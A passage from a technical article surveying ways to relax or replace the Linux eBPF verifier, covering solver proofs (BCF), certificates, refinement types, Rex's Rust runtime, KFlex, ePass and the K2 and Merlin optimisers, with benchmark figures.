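| after line 5, no jump | nothing | −136 |

The numbers −134 and −136 differ in a single bit, which the verifier has recorded as unknown. It has no record that the unknown bits are all copies of the same sign bit. It therefore goes on to line 6, where it would normally reject the program. With BCF it does this instead:

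1. It works backwards from the register concerned to find which instructions on the current path produced its value. Here that is the whole path from line 1.
2. It goes forward through those instructions again and writes down each operation as a formula, without simplifying or approximating. If $s$ is the random number, then after line 3 w1 is $t = (s \gg 31)\ \&\ {-134}$, where $\gg$ is the shift that copies the sign bit.
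3. It adds the outcome of each branch as a constraint. Reaching line 6 requires both $t \le -1$ and $t = -136$.
4. It saves its analysis and returns to user space with this condition and a handle to the saved state. If no value of $s$ satisfies the condition, no run can reach line 6.
5. The loader passes the condition to cvc5, a solver that decides whether any values satisfy a formula. The solver answers that none do and writes a proof of 715 steps, which takes up 17,244 bytes.
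6. The loader calls the kernel again with the handle and the proof. The kernel goes through the steps in order and checks that each one applies a permitted rule correctly, and that the last one gives the required conclusion.
7. The verifier resumes from the saved state, drops the impossible path and analyses the branches it had put aside. It accepts the program after ten instructions.

If a step is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof. The program has nine eight-byte instructions, and the proof is about 240 times its size. A person could make the same argument in two or three sentences, but each step of a formal proof does very little. One rule, for example, derives A from "A and B".

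The checker has 50 such rules. Sun notes that two would be enough in theory: bit-blasting, which rewrites arithmetic on whole numbers as logic on single bits, and resolution, which concludes "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". The other rules keep proofs short, which matters because checking time grows with proof length, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some formulas have only exponentially long proofs by resolution. According to Sun's patch for the checker, it also requires every step except the last to be used by a later one.

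The condition can also be a bound on a number. In the program with 501-byte map entries, the verifier loses track of how the position $v\ \&\ 511$ relates to r1, which holds the lower half of an unknown number $v$. BCF's formulas for both contain $v$, so the solver can prove that the position is at most 499. The verifier then narrows the register's range and accepts the write. The program with two stack traces in an 800-byte buffer needs only a proof that $usize + (800 - usize) \le 800$.

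Such a proof holds only for the path on which the verifier requested it, and this conflicts with state pruning. Suppose two paths meet at an instruction, each with two numbers in [0, 800]. On one path the numbers always add up to 800, and on the other they are unrelated. The verifier records identical states for both paths, so if it proved a later write safe on the first path and then pruned the second against it, it would accept an unsafe write. One of Sun's patches therefore turns off pruning against the earlier states that such a proof depends on, so the verifier analyses some code again.

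### How much of this the kernel has to trust

The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but a bug in it can at worst produce a proof that the kernel rejects. The kernel does have to trust the checker, which has about 5,000 lines. Sun argues that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier, because a developer can understand or add one rule without looking at the others. Someone who adds a field to the verifier's abstract state has to consider how every instruction changes it and how it affects pruning.

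The kernel must also trust the code that writes the condition. If BCF translated an instruction into the wrong formula, the solver could supply a valid proof of the wrong condition, and the verifier would accept an unsafe program. The first patch set changes almost 1,400 lines in the verifier, so besides adding a checker, BCF adds to code that developers find hard to maintain. The last patch in the set enables BCF for privileged users only.

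The running kernel produces the condition to be proved, so the loader needs either a solver on the same machine or a stored proof that fits that condition. A kernel with slightly different analysis rules may get stuck at a different instruction and require a different proof. A project such as Cilium, whose programs have to load on many kernels, would have to prepare proofs for each of them or install a solver alongside its loader.

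### Results on the 512 refused programs

With BCF, the verifier accepts 403 (79%) of the 512 refused programs that Sun obtained by recompiling existing projects. Proofs range from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest take just under 3 seconds to check. That is about thirty times as long as the verifier needed in 2019 to analyse a million instructions. Programs that the verifier accepts without BCF need no proofs.

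Sun's letter doesn't break down the other 109, but his rough list of error messages suggests several explanations. One message is "BPF program is too large", which means the verifier reached its limit on instructions analysed. No particular check has failed, so there is no condition to send to the solver. Other messages concern a load of the wrong size or a forbidden access to the program's context. The verifier applies a fixed rule in these cases, so a tighter range would not help. Some of the bytecode may also be unsafe, like the 32-bit copy of a packet pointer in Cilium, in which case no valid proof exists.

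Starovoitov had found many of the failures similar, and he asked which gaps the patches would close, since the BCF paper gave only three patterns: a write whose start and length always add up to a fixed size, the shift by 31, and a mask. If a few gaps account for most refusals, developers could close them in the verifier and would not need a proof checker.

Sun replied with further examples and explained that they all arise because the verifier doesn't track how registers relate to each other. In his Calico example, a program tests the same number against 6 twice. BCF keeps "not 6" as a constraint, so the contradiction is immediate. Another of his examples differs only in a constant. The 79% is a share of builds, many from the same sources, so the share of distinct gaps that BCF closes could be higher or lower.

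In February 2026, three months after Sun posted the patches, they were still a request for comments, meaning code that its author wants discussed before it is considered for merging. Kernel maintainers merged several smaller improvements that year, such as the circular numbers. In August they also merged Dwivedi's redesign of the verifier's error reports, which now include the chain of events that led to a refusal, according to the *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.h* (2026). The new reports make a false rejection easier to work around, though the developer still has to change the program.

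### Sharper rules and a test for dead paths

Sun's own example supports Starovoitov's suspicion. After the shift, the verifier has the signed range [−1, 0], which contains exactly the two values that can occur. The tightest range after the mask is [−134, 0], which excludes −136. The verifier's masking rule is too coarse to derive this range, so a sharper rule for that one instruction would have been enough.

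Vishwanathan et al. (2025) developed techniques to generate such rules automatically. They build on a method in which a program proposes a rule, a solver looks for inputs that refute it, and the program tries again with those inputs added. For masking with the ranges [142, 145] and [13, 15], a solver can refute the rule that uses only the ends of the ranges by finding 144 and 15, whose bitwise AND is 0. The search has separate requirements for soundness and precision, because a rule that always returns "any number" is sound but useless. Generated rules don't need a proof at load time, since a solver has already checked them for every input. But each rule describes one register at a time, so even the best one cannot express that two numbers add up to 800.

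The dead-path test of Vishwanathan and colleagues from November 2026 also stays within the verifier. It looks for contradictions between a register's range and its known bits. Suppose the range is [7, 9] and the bits are x10x, which allows 4, 5, 12 and 13. Comparing the smallest and largest values reveals nothing, since [7, 9] lies between 4 and 13. The test therefore asks for the next number after 7 that fits the bit pattern. This is 12, which is greater than 9, so no value fits both records and the path is dead. In general, a range $[L, U]$ and a pattern $a$ have a value in common exactly when $L$ fits the pattern or

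$$\mathrm{step}(a, L) \le U,$$

where $\mathrm{step}(a, L)$ is the smallest number above $L$ that fits $a$.

The function finds this number with a fixed sequence of bit operations, without trying candidates. It first copies the bits of 7 (0111) into the unknown positions of x10x, which gives 0101, or 5, and this is too small. The highest position where 5 and 7 differ is the second bit from the right, which the pattern fixes at 0, and changing the unknown bit below it cannot bring the result up to 7. The function therefore sets the next unknown bit above that position to 1 and clears the one below, which gives 1100, or 12. Vishwanathan and colleagues reduce the verifier's four ranges per register to at most twelve pieces to compare with the register's bit pattern.

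Each of five purpose-built test programs had a dead branch that would do something unsafe if it ran, such as leave unset a register that the program reads later. The existing verifier refused all five, but accepts them with the test added. The test changed no verdicts on 5,563 existing cases from the kernel's test suite and from Cilium. This is good evidence that the test breaks nothing, but it doesn't show how often developers meet such refusals, because the existing verifier already accepted all the Cilium cases and the rejected cases in the kernel's test suite are meant to be rejected.

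The dead-path test and BCF each help with cases that the other misses. In Sun's example, the range and the bits both allow −136, so the test finds no contradiction. In another experiment, Vishwanathan and colleagues put a loop of 350,000 iterations on a dead path. The existing verifier followed the loop past a million instructions and rejected the program. With the test, it accepted the program after ten instructions. BCF would presumably not help here, because the loop contains no failing check that could trigger a request for a proof.

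The step function is already in the mainline kernel, where developers also use it to tighten ranges.

### Certificates that replace the search

BCF sends a proof for one obstacle at a time, and the verifier still has to walk through the program. BMC's `hash_keys`, which uses up most of the limit on simple loops, would gain nothing. For such programs, a certificate would have to spare the kernel the walk itself. The following loop computes a hash of `len` bytes of a packet, where `len` comes from a 16-bit field:

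```
if (start + len > end)
    return;
for (i = 0, p = start; i < len; i++, p++)
    h = 31 * h + *p;
```

The Linux verifier would refuse the read, because it doesn't relate `i`, `p` and `len`, and with a check for every byte it would have to follow every pass. Suppose that the author instead supplies a loop invariant:

$$i \le len, \qquad p = start + i, \qquad start + len \le end.$$

The kernel then has only a few things to confirm:

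- The invariant holds at the start, where i is 0 and p equals start. The program has just tested that start + len does not exceed end.
- Each read is safe. Inside the loop i is less than len, so the byte at p ends at start + i + 1, which is at most start + len and so at most end.
- A pass preserves the invariant. Both i and p grow by one, and i + 1 is still at most len.
- The loop ends, because len − i falls by one on each pass and cannot drop below zero.

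The kernel checks the loop body once, whatever the value of `len`. Earlier kernels did something similar for iterator loops, but the verifier had to find the general state itself by widening. Here the certificate contains that state, which can be one that widening would never produce, such as a relation between three registers.

In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink and three colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (2026) propose certificates of this kind. A tool in user space analyses the program, finds the invariants and uses a solver to prove each memory access safe. A checker in the kernel then validates the program and its certificate using a small fixed set of rules specific to eBPF, without searching for invariants. If a proof fails, the tool can try to report to the developer whether it found values that break the program, lacks an invariant, or doesn't support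 the kind of reasoning needed.

The group has a preliminary prototype that handles some programs with loops and relationships between numbers. Fink reports that checking certificates can do particularly well on larger programs, where the verifier has to explore many paths, but his proposal for a talk in October 2026 gives no figures. The framework's hardest open problem is the safety policy, which has to cover every helper function, every kind of hook and every kernel object a program can hold, and change along with the kernel. The verifier's code contains these rules today, and someone would have to write them out in a form that both the certificate generator and the checker could use.

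Sun sketches a similar use for BCF's checker. User space would supply a set of abstract states for the start of each straight-line stretch of code. The kernel would analyse each stretch once per state, check that the results fit inside the states supplied for the stretches that follow, and request a proof where it could not confirm this alone. It would no longer need pruning or precision marks, but to guarantee termination it would still need a decreasing quantity such as len − i, or a run-time cut-off such as `may_goto`.

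*VEP* (2025) relies on facts that the programmer supplies as annotations. It consists of a verifier for annotated C programs, a compiler that carries the annotations into the bytecode, and a small proof checker for that bytecode. An annotation could state that the global function `weight` receives an index below 100. A checker could confirm this at each call, and the function would no longer need its extra test.

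Types can also serve as certificates. A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type, for example "a number below 100". In *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs*, Hamza and Zavalia (2025) built VeRefine, a tool that infers refinement types for a program's registers in user space, so that only the checker has to be trustworthy. A register may have different types at different points, since programs reuse the same few registers. VeRefine outperformed PREVAIL on most of the industrial programs they tried. It checks that a program stays within its memory and doesn't leak addresses, but not that it terminates, which the kernel would have to establish in some other way.

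### Who writes the proof

The designs differ mainly in how much they ask of the programmer:

| Design | What the kernel receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and colleagues | A general proof in the language of Lean, a proof assistant | Any tool in user space |
| BCF | A proof for each check that fails | A solver |
| *VEP* | Bytecode with annotations and proofs | The programmer, then the compiler |
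| VeRefine | Types for the registers | An inference tool |
| Fink | Invariants and proof steps | An analysis tool with a solver |

Writing proofs by hand takes a great deal of work. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines to cover about 10,000 lines of C. Few eBPF developers could put in anything close to that much work, so four of the five designs in the table generate most of the proof automatically. Solvers do well on conditions like those in BCF, which involve a few machine numbers and no loops. Loop invariants are harder because a tool has to find the right relation before it can prove anything.

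Language models now do some of the proof writing. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, by He, Li and colleagues, combines them with a search procedure to write proofs for systems software. Vishwanathan and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to develop the Lean proofs for their step function and dead-path test. They also checked the step function with a solver.

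The kernel's guarantee is the same whether a person or a machine writes the proof, because the checker applies the same rules to both. If the proof is wrong, the author only has to try again. Human arguments need checking as much as machine ones. Sun, reasoning by hand, overlooked that 0 minus 4 wraps around, and a solver asked to confirm his conclusion would have returned 0 as a counterexample.

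Machine proofs are often hard to learn from. In March 2026, kernel developers discussed whether to include a Lean proof in the description of a simplified step function. Sun hesitated because the proof relied mainly on an automatic procedure which, he wrote, "does not provide much insight". Nobody needs to read the 715 steps to load a program, but insight matters for a change to the verifier, because a maintainer will later have to modify the code and would like to know why it works.

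A proof covers only the statement that the kernel requires. If the safety policy is fixed, a machine that writes the program cannot make that statement easier to prove. In systems such as *VEP*, programmers also specify what their program should compute. A machine that writes both the program and the specification could choose a very weak specification, such as "the function returns some number". The checker would accept it because every function that returns satisfies it.

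A tool that generates certificates automatically can also try thousands of them and keep one that the kernel accepts. If the checker has a bug, this search may find it without anyone intending an attack, because the kernel would accept a certificate that exploits the bug just as it accepts a valid one. Fink lists malformed and adversarial certificates among the open questions, along with limits on certificate size. Even a valid certificate can take a long time to check. At the rate Sun reports for his largest proofs, the kernel would need three or four seconds for every 10 megabytes.

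## Rex, KFlex and safety checks made at run time

Certificates, like the verifier, establish a program's safety before it first runs. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (Jia, Sahu and colleagues, 2023) argues that some properties should be checked while the program runs instead. Whether a program ends can depend on its input, and a timer can stop one that runs too long. Proving in advance that a program ends for every input requires a large in-kernel analyser, which rejects some safe programs and has bugs of its own.

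Jia and colleagues also doubt that the proof guarantees as much as it seems to, because the verifier does not examine the code of helper functions. Linux 5.18 had 249 helpers, and developers were adding about 50 every two years. More than a third of them call 500 or more other kernel functions, directly or indirectly. In commit logs from 2021 and 2022, Jia and colleagues found fixes for 22 security-related bugs in the verifier and 18 in helpers. They see the verifier's strictness as one cause of the growth in helpers. When developers can't get something past the verifier, they add a helper, such as `bpf_loop`, that does it in unverified C.

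Researchers wrote two programs that passed the verifier but broke its guarantees. One called the helper `bpf_sys_bpf` with an argument that contained a null pointer. The verifier does not inspect arguments deeply enough to catch this, and the kernel crashed. The other nested several calls to `bpf_loop` and ran for 800 seconds while holding a lock that makes the kernel wait before freeing shared memory. The researchers calculate that such a program could run for millions of years with more nesting and tail calls.

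They propose that a safe programming language rule out bad memory accesses, type errors and jumps to arbitrary addresses, while run-time mechanisms handle termination, stack use and the release of locks and other resources.

### Rex: safe Rust and a timer

Jia and colleagues built such a system, Rex, on Linux 6.11. Its programs are written in Rust, whose compiler rejects code that could, for example, use memory after freeing it. Where the compiler can't determine whether an array index is valid, it inserts a comparison that runs with the program. Rust normally lets programmers switch off some of these rules inside blocks marked `unsafe`, but Rex forbids such blocks. It also forbids a few features that Rust classes as safe, such as `forget`, which skips an object's clean-up and could leave a lock held.

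A Rex program reaches the kernel only through a trusted library, the kernel crate, which wraps the existing helper functions. The crate has about 3,500 lines, of which 360 are unsafe Rust. When a program calls a helper to fill a buffer, the crate takes the length from the buffer's type, so the program cannot pass a wrong one. The crate gives programs packets as slices, which are pointers that carry a length, and Rust checks each access against that length.

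With no verifier, there is no limit on analysis, and the compiler cannot produce bytecode that the verifier misreads. The loop over 250,000 elements would load, and so would the program that writes to a map entry of 501 bytes, with at most one extra comparison per write. The crate's record of held resources makes it possible to stop such programs:

1. When the hook fires, a small routine in the kernel saves the current stack position, notes the time and moves to a stack reserved for Rex programs.
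2. Whenever the program acquires a lock or a reference to a kernel object, the crate records it in a buffer.
3. A timer on each processor fires at regular intervals. If the program has run for too long, the timer's code replaces the address of the program's next instruction with the address of a clean-up routine. If the program is inside a helper function at that moment, the timer's code only sets a flag, and the clean-up starts when the helper returns.
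4. The clean-up routine releases everything in the buffer. Control then goes back to the kernel with a default error code, as if the program had returned normally.

A failed bounds check leads straight to step 4. Ordinary Rust would also run any clean-up code the programmer had written for objects on the stack, but Rex skips it because that code could also fail.

The timer's interval and the program's time limit both equal the kernel's threshold for reporting a stalled processor, 21 seconds by default. A program that starts just after the timer fires has not quite reached its limit when the timer fires again, so it can run for almost 42 seconds. Rex cannot interrupt programs that run inside hardware interrupts. Jia and colleagues leave those programs to eBPF.

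Rex then removes the stopped program from the kernel, along with every map it used. It also removes all other Rex programs that share those maps, then the maps those programs used, and so on. Otherwise the remaining programs might keep using data that the stopped program left inconsistent.

### BMC rewritten in Rust

Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC, the Memcached cache that its developers had split into seven eBPF programs. Their version has 326 lines, compared with 513 in the C version. It needs no tail calls, so it doesn't save its progress in a map between programs. The loop that looks for write requests no longer needs a limit on how far it searches.

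On eight processor cores, Memcached alone answered 365,000 requests per second, the original BMC 1.92 million and the Rust version 1.98 million. The Rust version also makes bounds checks at run time, but Jia and colleagues think dropping the tail calls and better compilation more than offset the overhead. The comparison of code length somewhat favors Rex, since an eBPF version of BMC that used iterators might also need fewer splits.

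Small test programs show the costs more clearly:

| Operation | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| Run an empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
| Acquire and release a lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |

The extra 53 nanoseconds for a lock come from recording it and marking that a helper is running. If a program handles a million packets a second and takes one lock per packet, this extra work uses about 5% of one core. Looking up a map entry takes a few nanoseconds longer than in eBPF.

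Rex's safety depends on the Rust compiler, the crate and the code that stops programs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler is larger than the verifier, but argue that users can upgrade it more easily than a kernel, and that other groups are already testing and verifying it. eBPF's safety depends on its just-in-time compiler as well as the verifier. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) points out that a mistake in that compiler can make the machine code behave differently from the bytecode that the verifier approved. Rex has no just-in-time compiler in the kernel, but it still relies on most of the helpers that eBPF uses.

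The kernel can check eBPF bytecode from anyone, but it cannot tell whether a file of machine code came from the Rex compiler, so the 2023 proposal has the compiler sign its output and the kernel check the signature. The kernel would then have to trust whoever holds the signing key. Programs also need rebuilding for each kernel version, because the layout of kernel data changes.

Rex can also catch errors later than the verifier would. If a program reads one byte too far when a packet has an unusual length, the verifier would refuse it at load time. The Rust compiler accepts it and adds a check, so the mistake may appear only when such a packet reaches a working server, and the program and its maps are then removed. Jia and colleagues suggest adding tools that let programmers prove parts of their Rust code. They expect that fully automatic provers would again refuse correct code for reasons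 programmers can't see.

### KFlex: masks and cancellation points

KFlex keeps the verifier but gives it less to prove. Its design, described in *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, 2024), separates the kernel's memory and objects from the program's own memory. The verifier still checks every use of kernel memory and every call to a helper. The program gets its own heap, where it can allocate memory and build linked lists or trees, and run-time checks keep its heap accesses within bounds.

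KFlex checks a pointer at run time by masking it, which forces the address into the program's heap. In the KFlex paper's example, a heap of 256 bytes occupies addresses 256 to 511, and the program follows a faulty pointer to address 524. KFlex keeps only the lowest eight bits, which gives 12, and adds the start of the heap, which gives 268. A pointer already inside the heap is unchanged. The faulty access reaches the wrong place in the program's own data but cannot touch the kernel's. KFlex omits the mask where the verifier's ranges already show that an access stays inside the heap. Across operations on four kinds of data structure, it could omit 76% of the masks on average.

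Loops get a similar treatment. This one walks along a list until it finds a key:

```
while (e != NULL && e->key != key)
    e = e->next;
```

The verifier can't prove that a loop over a linked list ends, since the list might form a circle. KFlex inserts an extra read into each pass of the loop, through an address that is normally valid. If the program runs for too long, the kernel sets that address to zero, so the next inserted read fails. The kernel catches the failure and ends the program. The read takes almost no time because the address stays in the processor's fastest cache.

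Each place where this can happen is a cancellation point. For each one, the verifier works out in advance which kernel objects the program holds there and where it keeps them, so that the kernel can release them. Unlike Rex, KFlex therefore doesn't record resources during a normal run. But a program must release any kernel object it acquires in a pass through a loop by the end of that pass, because otherwise the list of objects would depend on how many passes the loop had made.

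KFlex admits loops without a known bound, custom data structures, and programs that hold several locks from its library. It doesn't help when the verifier rejects a program over its use of kernel memory. For example, the verifier would still reject Cilium's 32-bit copy of a packet pointer, because packets belong to the kernel. Jia and colleagues object in their Rex paper that KFlex inherits the verifier, and with it the mismatch between what the compiler produces and what the verifier accepts.

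Dwivedi and colleagues measured KFlex's overhead by comparing data structures built with it to the same ones in an unprotected kernel module. On average, KFlex's throughput was 9% lower and its latency 31.7% higher. An optional mode leaves reads unmasked, which is slightly faster but lets a program read any kernel memory.

The KFlex version of Memcached handles both reads and writes in the kernel. BMC handles only reads, because storing new values requires allocating memory on demand, which eBPF did not offer. The KFlex version answered 1.23 to 2.83 times as many requests as BMC, with the largest gain when 90% of requests were writes, and 2.33 to 3.01 times as many as ordinary Memcached. Most of the advantage over BMC therefore comes from handling writes in the kernel, which BMC could not do. The advantage also depends on code that KFlex's developers added to Linux to process the TCP connections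 that carry writes.

KFlex increases the amount of code that must be trusted, with 2,500 lines of changes to the verifier and just-in-time compiler and 8,000 lines of code that runs alongside programs. By 2024 kernel developers had merged some of the groundwork for cancellation. Starovoitov had separately added arenas, which resemble KFlex's heaps but are limited to 4 gigabytes.

### ePass: inserting the missing check

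ePass, by a group at the universities of Michigan and Texas, changes the refused program instead of the language or the verifier. Huang (2025), in *ePass*, describes the procedure. The kernel translates the bytecode into a form that is easier to edit, runs a series of small transformations called passes over it, translates it back and gives the result to the verifier. The verifier checks the inserted instructions like any others.

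A pass could, for example, insert the bounds test that programmers have to add by hand to the global function `weight`, which reads from a table of 100 entries. One ePass pass enforces bounds with a mask. A seven-bit mask would keep the index below 128, so the table would need 128 entries. Masking would also turn a wrong index into a valid one, so a mistake in the program would produce a wrong answer instead of a refusal.

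Another pass counts the instructions a program executes and ends the program when the count passes a limit. Huang reports that this pass got programs accepted that had failed with "program too large". A counter alone doesn't reduce the work the verifier does to analyze a loop, so a kernel with ePass presumably relaxes its limit on analysis for programs that have a counter. If so, the kernel's safety depends on the pass as well as the verifier.

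Huang's group collected 23 safe programs that the verifier had refused, drawing on GitHub, Stack Overflow and projects including Cilium. With suitable passes switched on, 21 of them loaded. The other two failed because ePass does not yet handle checks that span tail calls. Someone had to choose the passes and the sample is small, so the result shows that the method can work on real code but gives little idea of how often. In a separate test, ePass left the behaviour of 504 human-written programs unchanged.

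The passes also guard against errors that the verifier misses. One records which bytes of the stack a program has written and stops the program if it reads any others. Another checks the arguments of helper functions just before each call. Huang counts 14 published vulnerabilities of types that the existing passes can mitigate, but this count is a judgement based on type, not the result of testing the passes against 14 attacks. The stack pass slowed four packet programs by less than 2% on average, and the instruction counter added less overhead.

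There were 12 passes by December 2025, most of them under 100 lines according to Xiang, He and colleagues (2025). The eBPF Foundation reports that discussions with kernel developers that month led the group to change the architecture, so these measurements describe the earlier design.

A check inserted by ePass and a proof supplied through BCF can get the same program accepted, but they can take very different amounts of processor time. The largest BCF proofs take almost 3 seconds to check each time the program is loaded. A comparison that never fails takes perhaps a third of a nanosecond each time it runs. If it ran once per packet on a machine handling a million packets a second, it would take about two and a half hours to use as much processor time as the largest proof, and only moments to match a small one. Few users would notice either delay. The proof also shows that the access is always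 valid, whereas a check may one day fail and end the program in the middle of its work.

### What a stopped program leaves behind

All three systems protect the kernel when they stop a program, but they may leave the program's work unfinished. For example, the kernel might stop BMC after BMC has recognised a client's write but before it has invalidated its cached copy. If the cache stayed in use, later reads would return the old value. Rex prevents this by removing the cache together with the program, so reads go to Memcached, which has the new value.

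Deleting the data works for a cache because another copy exists, but it would be much worse for a program that counts each customer's traffic for billing or tracks which server is handling each connection. In the KFlex version of Memcached, the heap holds the stored values themselves, and an application may be using them at the same time. KFlex therefore removes the program but keeps the heap until the application closes it.

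The systems also differ in where they can interrupt a program:

| Mechanism | What triggers the stop | Where it can happen | The program's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `may_goto` | A loop has run for 250 milliseconds | At the marked point in the loop | Stays, and the program continues after the loop |
| Rex | A time limit of 21 seconds or more, or a failed check | Anywhere outside helper functions | Removed, with all programs that share it |
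| KFlex | A time limit of some seconds, or a read or write that hits missing memory | At the end of a pass, or at an access to the heap | Stays while an application has it open |

Removing an element from a doubly linked list takes two writes, one for each neighbour. Rex's timer can fire between them. KFlex's time limit takes effect only at the end of a pass through a loop, so it leaves the list intact if each pass makes one complete change. A faulty pointer can still stop a KFlex program between the two writes.

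Locks in the heap are a further problem. Dwivedi and colleagues give an example program that takes such a lock and then searches a list. They state that there are no kernel objects to release during the search, since the lock is in the program's own memory. If the kernel stopped the program during the search, the lock would apparently stay held, and an application waiting for it would wait indefinitely.

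When KFlex stops a program, it restores only the kernel to a sound state. Dwivedi and colleagues accept this and describe the stopped program as incorrect anyway, but the fault can lie with the application instead. An application thread can share a lock with a KFlex program, and the kernel may suspend the thread while it holds the lock. KFlex gives the thread an extra 50 microseconds to finish, but if that isn't enough, the program in the kernel waits for the lock until KFlex cancels it.

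When KFlex stops a program, security hooks deny the request and network hooks let the packet through, unless the programmer supplies a function that decides otherwise. By default, a firewall attached to a network hook would therefore let packets through after a stop.

Databases avoid half-finished work by using transactions, which undo all changes if something goes wrong. VINO, an experimental 1990s operating system, ran its kernel extensions inside transactions, but Dwivedi and colleagues point out that an extension's changes took effect at once and other code could see them before the transaction ended. VINO used its log of changes to release locks and restore the kernel, so they argue that KFlex offers an equivalent guarantee. A programmer can protect the program's own data by preparing a new version separately and switching to it with a single write at the end, so that the old version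 remains in place if the program stops earlier. This takes extra memory and copying, and the programmer has to think of doing it.

Proving that a program terminates avoids these problems only if the program also finishes soon enough. The verified program that ran for 800 seconds would in principle have ended, but no administrator could wait for it, and restarting the machine to stop it would destroy far more than the program's own work. The kernel also has no way to stop such a program cleanly, because the verifier was designed on the assumption that nobody would need to.

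Even delays far below a second can matter. In *PeeR*, Carin, Holmes and colleagues describe how eBPF programs at performance-critical hooks run in a mode that the kernel's scheduler cannot see or interrupt, so a long-running program delays everything queued behind it. Their system pauses programs and resumes them later, which avoids both the delay and the half-finished work. It pauses them at calls to helper functions, where the verifier has already ensured that the program's state is clean.

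A small program can be guaranteed to end soon without being stopped partway. If the verifier follows its loops pass by pass and it makes no helper calls or tail calls, it ends within about a millisecond. Once a program calls `bpf_loop` or another helper that can take a long time, the verifier's proof no longer gives a useful time limit. The kernel then has to let the program finish, however long that takes, or have a way to stop it and accept what it leaves behind.

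## K2 and other automatic code generators

The developers of Cilium and BMC rewrote their programs by hand until the verifier accepted them. Compilers had to produce acceptable bytecode long before language models wrote any, and the verifier refuses some rewrites that are correct for every input. For example, a compiler could replace two one-byte writes that zero neighbouring bytes of the stack with a single two-byte write, but the verifier refuses it if the address is odd, because two-byte writes to the stack must start at an even address. A compiler can also usually replace "put 0 in a register, then store the register" with one instruction that stores 0 directly. The verifier refuses that instruction if the address lies in the program's context, the structure the kernel uses to describe an event.

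*Synthesizing Safe and Efficient Kernel Extensions for Packet Processing* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2021) describes how a compiler that optimises freely produces code that the verifier refuses, while one that keeps to acceptable code misses many optimisations. The paper's compiler, K2, searches at random for programs and considers correctness, safety and speed at every step.

### The random search

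K2 starts from Clang's bytecode and looks for a shorter or faster program that does the same thing. It repeats these steps until its time runs out:

1. It changes the current program at random. It may replace an instruction, an operand or two instructions in a row, change the width of a memory access, or blank out an instruction.
2. It runs the new program on a set of test inputs, using its own interpreter outside the kernel.
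3. If the program passes every test, K2 asks a solver whether it matches the original on all inputs. Solver queries also check that it is safe.
4. It computes a cost and decides whether to continue from the new program or the old one.

The cost of a program $p$ is

$$f(p) = \alpha\,\mathrm{err}(p) + \beta\,\mathrm{perf}(p) + \gamma\,\mathrm{safe}(p).$$

The error term measures how far a candidate's outputs are from the original program's. The performance term counts extra instructions or adds up an average time for each instruction. K2 has to estimate running time because it could not run most candidates in the kernel, where the verifier would refuse them. The safety term is zero for a safe program and very large for an unsafe one.

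If each random change is as likely as its reverse, K2 always accepts a proposed program with a lower cost, and accepts one whose cost is higher by $d$ with probability $e^{-kd}$, where $k$ is a constant. With $k = 1$, it accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 10 about once in 22,000 times. Accepting increases matters because K2 may have to pass through worse programs to reach a better one. For the same reason, it gives unsafe programs a small chance of becoming the current program.

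### Equivalence and safety as questions for a solver

To compare a program $P$ with a candidate $Q$, K2 writes down what each instruction does as a formula and asks the solver for values that satisfy

$$\mathrm{in}_P = \mathrm{in}_Q \;\wedge\; \text{steps of } P \;\wedge\; \text{steps of } Q \;\wedge\; \mathrm{out}_P \neq \mathrm{out}_Q.$$

If the solver finds no input on which the two programs differ, they are equivalent. Otherwise, K2 adds the input it found to its tests. Suppose the original multiplies r2 by r1, and the candidate shifts r2 left by two bits, which multiplies it by 4. The solver might return r1 = 3 and r2 = 1, for which the results are 3 and 4. But if K2 can work out that r1 is always 4 at that point, it adds this fact to the formula. The solver then finds no difference, and K2 can keep the faster shift.

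K2's comparisons were too slow at first because they involved large formulas. One comparison for a 94-instruction program from Cilium took more than 24 hours. K2 now compares short stretches of code, keeps separate records for the stack, the packet and each map, and fills in addresses it can work out beforehand. The same comparison now takes 6.7 milliseconds.

K2 uses the solver to check safety in the same way. If a program looks up a map entry and reads through the returned pointer without a null check, the solver returns an input for which the entry is missing. K2 then tests later candidates on that input, so it can reject many with the same mistake without calling the solver again.

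K2 also checks its rewrites against the verifier's own rules, such as the ban on storing a constant in the context. Xu and colleagues added these checks whenever one of K2's programs failed to load. K2 therefore discards some correct rewrites only because the kernel would refuse them. Only the best programs at the end of the search reach the kernel's verifier, which accepted all 38 that Xu and colleagues loaded.

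### Results

K2 made all 19 benchmark programs shorter than Clang's best version, by 6% to 26% and by 14% on average. Four of them show how much the effort varied:

| Program | Instructions, Clang | Instructions, K2 | Candidates until the best | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `xdp_redirect_err` | 18 | 16 | 889 | 10 seconds |
| `from-network` | 39 | 29 | 4,312,839 | 1.9 hours |
| `xdp_fwd` | 155 | 128 | 2,851,203 | 1.7 hours |
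| `xdp-balancer` | 1,771 | 1,607 | 10,251,406 | 46.5 hours |

The gains in speed were smaller. Throughput rose by at most 4.75%. Average delay per packet fell by 1% to 55%, but the 55% comes from a test that sent packets slightly faster than Clang's version could handle them, so packets queued up. At a low load, K2 cut the same program's delay by 12%. K2 handles only programs without loops, and only one of the 19 programs, `xdp-balancer`, had more than 155 instructions.

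### Merlin and EPSO

Mao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Merlin*, replaced K2's search with six fixed optimisations. The most productive one concerns alignment. When a compiler cannot tell that an address is even, it reads a two-byte number as two separate bytes, shifts one and combines them, which takes four instructions. Merlin works out the alignment from pointer offsets and uses a single read. Merlin optimised `xdp-balancer` in about a twentieth of a second, about 3.2 million times faster than K2, and handled programs of up to 33,765 instructions within 13 seconds.

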